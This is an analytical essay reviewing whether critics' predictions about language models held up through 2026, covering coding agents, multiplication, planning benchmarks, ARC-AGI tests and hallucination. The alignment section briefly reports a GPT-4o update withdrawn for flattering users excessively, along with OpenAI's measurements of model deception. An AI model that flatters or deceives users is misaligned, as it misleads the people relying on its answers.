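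The word he added that July, "agents", refers to systems in which a model picks the next step, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats this until the task is finished. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus reminded readers that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. For most kinds of work, this didn't happen. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, by Newport, describes a case in which ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport made an exception for programming, and wrote that other kinds of work had no equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

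Part of the reason may be that programs are easy to check. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job and gets each one right 80% of the time. If nothing catches its mistakes, it finishes correctly about once in a hundred attempts:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

Now suppose that a test catches every wrong step and the agent may try each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the whole job succeeds much more often:

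0.992²⁰ ≈ 85%

Real tests miss some errors, and a model that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true gain is smaller. But a programmer can often write a test that runs in seconds, whereas a travel agent may not learn that a booking is for the wrong hotel until the customer arrives. So whether a model is reliable enough to connect to another program depends on what checks its output, which Marcus didn't mention in his prediction.

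Programmers report a big change around the end of 2025. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) calls November 2025 an inflection point, especially for coding. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) describes writing a last line of code by hand late that year, after almost four decades of programming, and shipping plenty of AI-written code since. In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, claimed in a widely read essay that models now handled the whole job, including opening the application and testing its features. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) names Marcus as one of the essay's critics.

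These are testimonials, and none includes a failure rate. Even so, an experienced programmer who no longer writes code by hand relies all day on a model's output to feed other programs. A coding agent whose work needs review may not be reliable by a bank's standards, but it is useful enough that the fourth prediction, read without qualification, is wrong.

Marcus attributes the success to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he wrote that Claude Code was that advance and that it was neurosymbolic. One part of the program's leaked source code is 3,167 lines long and has 486 branch points, nested up to twelve deep. Marcus argued that Anthropic had used old-fashioned if-then rules where it couldn't trust a language model to get patterns right.

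The leak does show that Claude Code is more than a language model, and Marcus can partly defend his prediction by pointing to its original wording. If connecting a model to other software takes thousands of lines of rules, the connection is hard to call simple and direct. But nearly all large programs are full of if-then rules, so counting them doesn't show that they do the reasoning. And any model connected to a database combines a neural network with conventional software. If that's enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the success that the fourth prediction ruled out would count in Marcus's favour.

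The timing also suggests that the models mattered. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, but Fowler and Willison put the turning point in November, when new models arrived. Fowler particularly credits one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, together with the software around it. A direct experiment would run the old and new models in the same version of Claude Code, then run the new model in a much simpler program. A large performance gap between the programs would support Marcus's explanation, while a large gap between the models would count against it.

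### Diplomacy, driving and robots

Fifth, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 by itself would not be an artificial general intelligence. For example, he said that without external aids it would not be able to beat Meta's Cicero at Diplomacy, drive a car reliably, or guide a robot with anything like the versatility of Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*.

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero had recently finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. It combined a language model with a separate planning program, so it was the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommends. A match between Cicero and an unaided GPT-4 would have been easy to judge, but nobody seems to have published one. A win by a language model with its own planner and memory wouldn't count, because of the condition about external aids.

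Nobody made a serious attempt to have GPT-4 or GPT-5 drive a car alone either. Both often took seconds to answer, which is too slow for traffic. The driverless taxis now in service use systems built for driving. No robot is close to matching Rosie. Marcus deserves credit for giving specific examples, but hardly anyone had predicted the opposite.

Marcus's broader claim was more controversial. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and had used GPT-4 before its release. Their claim was still compatible with Marcus's, since an incomplete version would not be able to take on arbitrary tasks. In *GPT-5 hot take*, written on the day GPT-5 launched, Marcus called it obvious that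 the new model was not general either. In September 2026, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence with GPT-6 Astra, but that model came two generations after GPT-4, which Marcus's prediction was about.

The same item ended with a description of GPT-4 as a "turbocharged pastiche generator", good for brainstorming and first drafts. People commonly used it that way in 2023, but the phrase poorly describes Fowler's use of language models in 2026, or a solution to one of Knuth's problems.

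### Alignment

The sixth prediction was that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, would remain critical and unsolved. Marcus wrote that GPT-4 would be unable to reliably follow a shared set of human values, namely helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. He also expected that people would find examples of concealed bias within days or months, and that some of its advice would be "head-scratchingly bad".

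A single piece of bad advice would make the last part of the prediction true, and the Bing chatbot had already given some, about a user's marriage, before GPT-4 was officially released. The part about values is more interesting because people disagree about how to weigh them against each other. When a reader raised this in 2022, Marcus agreed that there were trade-offs and no perfect consensus, but thought there was enough agreement to get started.

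GPT-5's launch illustrated the trade-offs. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to that model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Many users evidently liked a model that OpenAI had struggled to keep honest, so making ChatGPT more truthful could make it seem less helpful to them.

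At the launch, OpenAI also showed a chart comparing how often its models deceived users, and the bars didn't match the numbers. Marcus wondered whether the chart was deceptive or just confused. The mistake was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about alignment. The fact that OpenAI was still measuring deception is better evidence for his prediction.

As of late 2026, none of the leading companies claims to have solved alignment. The prediction has held, but almost everyone who worked on alignment in 2022 would have agreed with it. Marcus gave a more specific warning the same month, that people would start to die in connection with chatbots, and he says it came true in 2023.

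### Scaling as part of the solution

Marcus's last prediction was much longer-term. He wrote that scaling would be useful only up to a point, and that trustworthy general intelligence would come from more structured systems, with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. He predicted that within a decade, and maybe much sooner, AI research would turn from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques. He also predicted that historians writing in 2043 would see an early overemphasis on language models. When he reviewed the list at the start of 2025, he counted this prediction as "still pending", since the decade runs until the end of 2032.

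Marcus and Alexander were closer on this than their exchange suggests. In the post declining the bet, Alexander put a 90% chance on artificial general intelligence descending in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He put 66% on this happening without a further shift to the neurosymbolic additions Marcus recommends, and 40% on it happening without any further shift in approach. That left a 24% chance of a descendant of GPT-3 with Marcus's additions. Marcus allowed that language models might be part of the eventual solution, and he answered the title question of his *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so".

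Researchers have certainly moved beyond pure scaling, but only partly in the direction Marcus named. Tools that run code fit his description well, but reasoning models fit it less well because nobody builds the knowledge or the rules of inference into them. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from February 2025, objected that reasoning models are still fundamentally language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results. Its writer agreed that scaling would run out at some point, but said it clearly hadn't yet.

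Marcus concluded from GPT-5 that pure scaling "simply isn't the path to AGI". But GPT-5 was a poor test of pure scaling, because OpenAI did not publish its size and the product depended partly on reasoning training. Its disappointing reception can't show how a much larger network of the old design would have performed.

He also cited a new study from Arizona State University, in which researchers called reasoning models' written steps a brittle mirage outside the range of their training data. He said the team had found this "even in the latest, greatest models", but the researchers had trained small networks from scratch so that they could control the training data exactly. That makes the result cleaner, but someone still has to show that it applies to a model the size of GPT-5.

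### "Right on the money"

Marcus wrote in early 2025 that his predictions, apart from the one still pending, had largely held for every model released in 2024. When he reissued them in July, he said he had been "right on the money" about GPT-4. On the day GPT-5 came out, he wrote that none of the problems on his list appeared to have been solved.

His cheerful opening was less accurate. He had again guaranteed that the new model would blow minds and totally eclipse the last one. After the launch he wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, a rival model from the month before, and worse on one test of unfamiliar puzzles. He said the prediction he got most deeply wrong was that OpenAI would save the name for something truly remarkable. Traders on the betting site Polymarket were disappointed too, and in about an hour they cut their estimate of OpenAI's chance of having the best model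 at the end of August from 75% to 14%.

How big an improvement GPT-5 was depends on which model it is compared with. *How GPT-5 surprised me*, a column in the Oman Observer, describes GPT-5 as a leap to use and attributes the muted reaction to the models OpenAI had released in between, including the powerful o3 four months earlier. Someone who went straight from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 might well have been amazed. Marcus's guarantee compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, so he may have judged himself too harshly.

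His critics' best reply is that much of the list would be true of any imperfect system. One reader of the 2025 version replaced GPT-5 with an invented human expert and found that nearly everything still applied, since surgeons have operated on the wrong knee and eyewitnesses confidently remember things that never happened. Another reader answered that a person can be held responsible and can do only so much damage, while software repeats its mistakes on a huge scale. That is a good reason to demand more of a machine than of a person, but it doesn't make the list more useful for distinguishing a model that fails one time in five from one that fails one time in five hundred.

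*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, the forum post that reported GPT-4's perfect score, asked Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and would mostly still work on GPT-5. If Marcus had published a hundred of them in the spring of 2023, or had given them to a third party to keep them out of the training data, anyone could have counted how many GPT-5 still failed in August 2025.

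## 2023 to 2026: multiplication, planning and unfamiliar puzzles

Other critics did publish tests that anyone could repeat on a later model. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues used multiplication, Kambhampati's group used planning problems, and Chollet designed puzzles that a model couldn't prepare for by reading. A computer can generate thousands of new multiplications and planning problems, and Chollet's team keeps some of its puzzles private, so contamination is less of a concern than with Marcus's short stories. Scores on all three tests have risen greatly, but most of the rise came with reasoning models, and the critics had mostly been writing about plain language models.

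### Long multiplication

GPT-2 did badly on Bender and Koller's simple sums, and GPT-3 was better only with small numbers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that, given some solved examples, the model got every two-digit addition right but only about 9% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as they increased the numbers to five digits. They used the method that children learn at school to count the steps in each problem. For 35 × 90, the steps are:

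- 0 × 5 = 0 and 0 × 3 = 0, so the first row is 0.
- 9 × 5 = 45, so write 5 and carry 4.
- 9 × 3 = 27, plus the carried 4 is 31, so the second row is 315.
- Shift the second row one place to the left and add the rows: 0 + 3,150 = 3,150.

Each step of a long multiplication is easy, but a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong. A model that answers immediately also has to do most of the calculation before it produces its first token, because it writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from all the digits to its right.

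Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. A second version, trained on examples with written working, showed the same pattern. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size not included in its training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The researchers concluded that the models mostly match pieces of a problem to calculations in their training data, without learning the general method.

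Based on this, they claimed more broadly that transformers, the type of network behind all the language models in the earlier sections, "could be inherently limited" at tasks with many dependent steps. They also argued that the problem "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution", because these networks produce one token after another.

Dziri and colleagues also gave a proof that resembles LeCun's argument about multiplying errors but allows for recovery. It shows that accuracy still falls almost to zero on long problems if a model is much less likely to recover from a mistake than to make one. They assumed recovery was this unlikely because in their set-up it happens only by luck, when a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer. A model that rereads its working and redoes a line can recover in another way, and the proof gives no reason to think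 that this is rare.

### Multiplication with and without working

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers and o1 with numbers of more than nine digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reported that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with as little reasoning as possible, and 97.8% with as much as possible. Other models gained less from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 20.6% to 42.2%.

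An informal check in June 2026 had even better results. According to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), a web page that its author has kept updating, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35 on problems of up to nine digits. A model that is wrong 8% of the time would still get 35 out of 35 about once in twenty attempts, so these scores don't establish that the models never make mistakes. The page contrasts the result with May 2025, when no model passed the nine-digit problem. But the answer key for that problem was wrong in 2025 because JavaScript had rounded the roughly 18-digit product, so a correct answer would presumably have been marked wrong.

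*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written working, most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. This is a large improvement on GPT-4's 59%, though the size of the numbers models can multiply has grown by only a digit or two in three years.

Accuracy also still falls with length in addition, an easier operation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers without running code. All of them fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The marking was generous, since a response passed if any number in it was correct. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, failing mainly when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly.

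GPT-5's results contradict one claim in *Faith and Fate* but not another. Dziri and colleagues wrote that systematic problem-solving doesn't emerge from "maximum likelihood training", the ordinary training to predict the next token. GPT-5's 97.8% doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI also trained it with rewards for right answers. But their prediction about step-by-step solutions was wrong for numbers of this size. GPT-5 produces one token after another, as GPT-3 did, and written steps seem to have raised GPT-5's score from 14% to 98%. A strict reader could object that the prediction was about instructing a model to write such steps, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write them. However, Dziri and colleagues had tried training too, and presented their proof as applying to all models that generate text token by token. They can still point out that their standard was 100% accuracy, including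 on problems larger than those in training, and the results on addition show that several leading models didn't reach it.

The word "inherently" has held up less well, because researchers have since found a fault in the training. After standard training, small transformers with two to twelve layers all got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. They had not learned to store early results and retrieve them for later digits. The university reported in *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* that one addition to the two-layer model's training brought it to 99% without any written working, so a network of that kind could evidently do the task all along.

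There is also some evidence that size alone moves models away from memorising. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines the mistakes of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The small models did best on multiplications that are common in web text. The larger models' wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, as happens when a person gets the last digit right but mishandles a carry. This is indirect evidence that the larger models do something like long multiplication internally, though they still had trouble with carries.

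### Stacking blocks

Kambhampati put his claim in the titles of two of his group's papers, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022) and *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes plans, and a conventional program checks them and returns the faulty ones for another attempt.

The group's test is *PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others, who offered it as a marker of progress. Its best-known problems are about toy blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a problem of this type with four blocks. Block 3 is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 2 is alone on the table. The goal is to have 2 on 4 and 3 on 1. The shortest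 solution is:

1. Take 3 off 1 and put it on the table.
2. Take 1 off 4 and put it on the table.
3. Pick up 2 and put it on 4.
4. Pick up 3 and put it on 1.

Each line is two actions, so the plan has eight actions. Block 3 starts in the right place, but the solver has to move it away and later put it back. A solver who only moved blocks closer to their final positions would get stuck.

PlanBench also contains a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which misleading words replace the names of the actions and conditions, so that taking one block off another becomes "feast". A third version uses random strings of letters. The rules are the same in all three, so a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, does equally well on them. If a language model does much worse when the names change, it must have been getting help from the familiar words.

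*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM on planning problems with at most five blocks and called the models "pretty ineffective". In a preliminary trial, 70% of human participants found a shortest plan.

By September 2024, the best plain model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary block problems. Earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and none of those with random names. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of those with random names. Its accuracy fell quickly on 110 harder block problems.

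The group responded in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) by putting o1 in a new category, large reasoning models (LRMs), and keeping its old conclusion for plain language models. It still believed that "approximate retrieval alone" can't solve planning in general. It also reported that on the problems with random names, o1-preview took an average of 111 seconds, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

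Later models improved on much longer plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems from eight types in the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and used a separate program to check every plan. They have since added newer models, and these are the numbers of problems solved:

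| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini often identified the standard problem from its structure even when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues saw this in its written reasoning for four of the eight problem types, including the blocks. If Gemini's success depended on this recognition, its score should have fallen more on the other four types when the names changed. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others, so memory of old solutions doesn't seem to explain the result.

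The comparison favors the models in hardware, since they needed large clusters of expensive chips while the conventional planners ran on a single processor core for at most half an hour. Gemini also did much worse than the planners on some types of problem. It solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while one planner solved 34. Any valid plan counted, however long. In the blocks problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the new piles from the bottom, which always works and takes at most four actions per block. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

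These results refute the claim that no language model can make a plan, but GPT-4.1's results support the claim if it is limited to plain models. GPT-4.1, a large model from April 2025, solved 20 problems out of 360 and none with random names. Kambhampati's practical advice also still holds. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 problems, so a user who needs to know which plans will work still needs a program to check them.

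### The Tower of Hanoi

Shortly before GPT-5 came out, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models had a limit of their own. They tested the models on puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to go from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. Two disks take three moves: the small one to the spare peg, the large one to the target, and the small one on top. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the work.

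DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle 18.2% of the time with eight disks and never with nine. Models also wrote less reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them, according to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The Apple group took this as a sign of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

A sudden collapse doesn't need a sudden failure of reasoning, however. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is then:

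five disks, 31 moves: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%

seven disks, 127 moves: 0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 28%

nine disks, 511 moves: 0.99⁵¹¹ ≈ 0.6%

Accuracy on the whole puzzle drops steeply as disks are added, even though the model is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation with ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be no use, and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves requested grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. The paper found a similar decline on a task from *Faith and Fate*, even with the method written out in the prompt. That task was to choose numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours and the total is as large as possible.

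The Apple group had replied to a related objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. It then failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. But this only shows that random sampling wasn't the main source of the errors. The most probable token can still occasionally be wrong.

The better evidence came from another puzzle, in which people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Models failed with three pairs of people, even though that version takes only 11 moves to solve. If the errors were independent slips, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong for its success rate to fall to 5%. An error rate that high suggests difficulty with the moves themselves. Some of the larger river puzzles turned out to have no solution, which was an embarrassing mistake in the experiment,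 but it doesn't affect the result for three pairs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, while the full list has 32,767 moves. The reply concluded that the models' reasoning was intact and that the Apple group had confused a long answer with a hard problem. The criticism about length is a good one, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. But the experiment, which the reply calls preliminary, doesn't show that the models' reasoning was intact, because programming textbooks have used this puzzle for decades and a model could have copied the program from memory.

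The best-known later attempt solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making over a million moves without an error. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the task was split so that a model made only one move at a time, and answers from several attempts were combined. *LEAD* (2026) explains that one advantage of isolated steps is that the model no longer sees its earlier text, so a mistake there can't lead it into further mistakes. Kambhampati could fairly count this result as support for his view, since ordinary software organised the process, although a language model chose the moves.

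The error rate must also vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of Corrêa and colleagues' problems about lifts. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a plan that long would be valid about three times in a hundred million.

### Grids that no model has seen

Chollet published the first version of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule. In an invented example, a green square in the top right corner becomes a green stripe down the whole right-hand side. In the next pair, a grey square halfway down the left edge becomes a grey stripe from there to the bottom. The rule is that colours run downwards, so a blue square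 in the middle of a new grid should become a blue stripe from there to the bottom. Most people find these tasks easy.

Plain language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by Chollet for the foundation that runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Simple programs that tried many possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier. Chollet argued that a language model stores millions of small procedures from its training text and fetches one that fits the prompt. Such a system can become very skilled at familiar tasks, he wrote, but "it cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly".

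In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on private tasks. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task, at a cost of about $26 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at an estimated $4,560 a task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody knows how much it helped.

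Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also took it as confirmation of his view, writing that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He said o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models by searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the task.

Chollet was right that larger versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 hadn't solved the test. But he acknowledged that his account of how o3 worked was speculation, and it now looks doubtful for reasoning models in general. A month later DeepSeek published the design of R1, which writes a single long chain of reasoning without a separate search program. If reasoning in ordinary text is enough, the change was mainly in the training, and Chollet's phrase "architecture is everything" describes it poorly.

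He made a clearer forecast in the same post, writing that early data suggested his next test, ARC-AGI-2, might reduce o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would score over 95%. OpenAI never released the version of o3 that he had tested, so the forecast is hard to check exactly. But when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, GPT-4.5 and the smaller o3-mini both scored 0%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

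### Games without instructions

By then ARC Prize had replaced the grids with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the new test in March, describes environments in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan without instructions. People could solve all of the environments, but the leading models scored below 1%.

The scores aren't simply percentages of games won. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level compares the number of actions that the model took with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The score is the square of that ratio, with a maximum of 1:

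(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when the person took 10 scores 1% for that level. The near-zero scores in March therefore partly reflected inefficient play, and a model that became three times as efficient could raise its score ninefold.

Scores rose quickly. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% about three months later. Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that someone extrapolating the trend would expect models to master the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

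Both of Astra's scores are genuine, and they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two:

- **Standard:** the same simple interface for every company's models. A model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its other reasoning disappears after each action. Astra's best score was 62.7%.
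- **Provider Adapter:** the interface uses features that the model's maker designed for it. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 99.9%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected that comparison, which the site had also made in earlier coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

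OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, after Sol scored 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed the record. The title of OpenAI's post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), suggests a starting point of about 13%, so the 38.3% may not be comparable with the official 7.8% either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

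The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because all the models play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so Astra's 99.9% counts under Chollet's rule.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize had also guessed that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The guess was wrong for Astra, which used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning. The foundation reported this and called Astra a step change, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

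Critics have better grounds to doubt how well such gains transfer. Anthropic already knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 when it developed Opus 5 and could have used it to design the model's training. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results would be expected if some of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from practice at that type of game. The report gives no Witness score for Astra, so it doesn't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

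Chollet's criterion for general intelligence is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each of his tests has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years before a model scored above 85%, the second at most 16 months before one reached 90%, and the third less than six months if the Provider Adapter counts. This trend doesn't meet his criterion, because somebody may already be designing a fourth test.

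### Is a reasoning model a language model?

Kambhampati's group distinguishes large language models (LLMs) from large reasoning models (LRMs), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists "Base LLMs" apart from "Reasoning Systems". If a reasoning model is a language model with more training, much of what the critics said about language models has turned out wrong, but if it is a different kind of system, the successes since 2024 are little evidence for or against their claims.

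Reasoning models still produce text one token at a time, which is the argument for counting them as language models. Several critics, including LeCun and Dziri and colleagues, had given this as the reason language models would fail. Anyone who argues that a system can't reason because it generates one token at a time has to accept a reasoning model as a counterexample. Excluding reasoning models would also make it too easy to defend a claim about language models, because any model that succeeded could be given a new name.

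On the other side, reasoning models are trained differently. A plain model learns to imitate text. OpenAI and DeepSeek also reward a reasoning model when its answers are right, so it can pick up methods that lead to correct answers even if they are rare in the training text. Kambhampati objected to relying on retrieval, and Chollet to relying on bigger versions of the same models. Neither said that no further training could help. The measurements also fit their view, since GPT-4.1 could hardly plan, and GPT-5 could hardly multiply large numbers when it had to answer almost immediately.

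Whether reasoning models are a fair test of a critic's prediction depends on the reason the critic gave. They are a fair test of arguments about producing tokens one by one, but a poor test of arguments about imitation or size. A critic who predicted only that the next chatbot wouldn't be able to plan was wrong regardless, because customers got a chatbot that could.

Testing the same network with and without reasoning would help, but turning reasoning off doesn't turn a reasoning model back into a plain one. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. It had already been trained to reason, and it could still write notes as it played. The Standard run without reasoning also cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run with the most reasoning, which suggests that Astra was doing a good deal of extra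 work outside its reasoning.

Even a ban on all visible working may not be enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got more four-digit multiplications right with meaningless filler tokens added. The filler contains no steps to copy, but it gives the network more computation before it answers. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one plain model, one on more text and the other with rewards for correct answers, using equal computing power. Both would then get the same new planning problems and the same room for written working.

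## 2022 to 2026: the prediction that models would keep making things up

Reasoning training made models much better at multiplication and planning, but it didn't steadily reduce hallucination. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave wrong answers to questions about people roughly twice as often as o1, a weaker reasoning model. Critics had been predicting since 2022 that models would keep making things up, while several people in the industry had predicted that they would stop, some by specific dates.

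### Forecasts from both sides

One of the seven predictions Marcus wrote in December 2022 was that with GPT-4, "Fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced". ChatGPT had recently generated the claim that churros are good for surgery because their small size allows more precision. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned computer-generated answers.

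He later used other wordings. In GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), he said that GPT-5 would also hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and that he expected the same of GPT-6. For 2024 he predicted "no robust solution to hallucinations". These wordings set very different standards. A model that rarely invented facts would fulfil a prediction that it would hallucinate, but not a prediction that hallucinations would be "common".

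Bender made a more basic objection, telling the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt …*). She said the problem was "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". On this view, a low error rate isn't enough for work that can't tolerate the remaining errors.

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?", and that Marcus said he had offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and got no reply. Marcus then posted that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz gives only Marcus's side. If Marcus was right, the two men may hardly have disagreed about the future, because a model that is wrong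 20% of the time could satisfy Suleyman's forecast and still hallucinate commonly by Marcus's standard.

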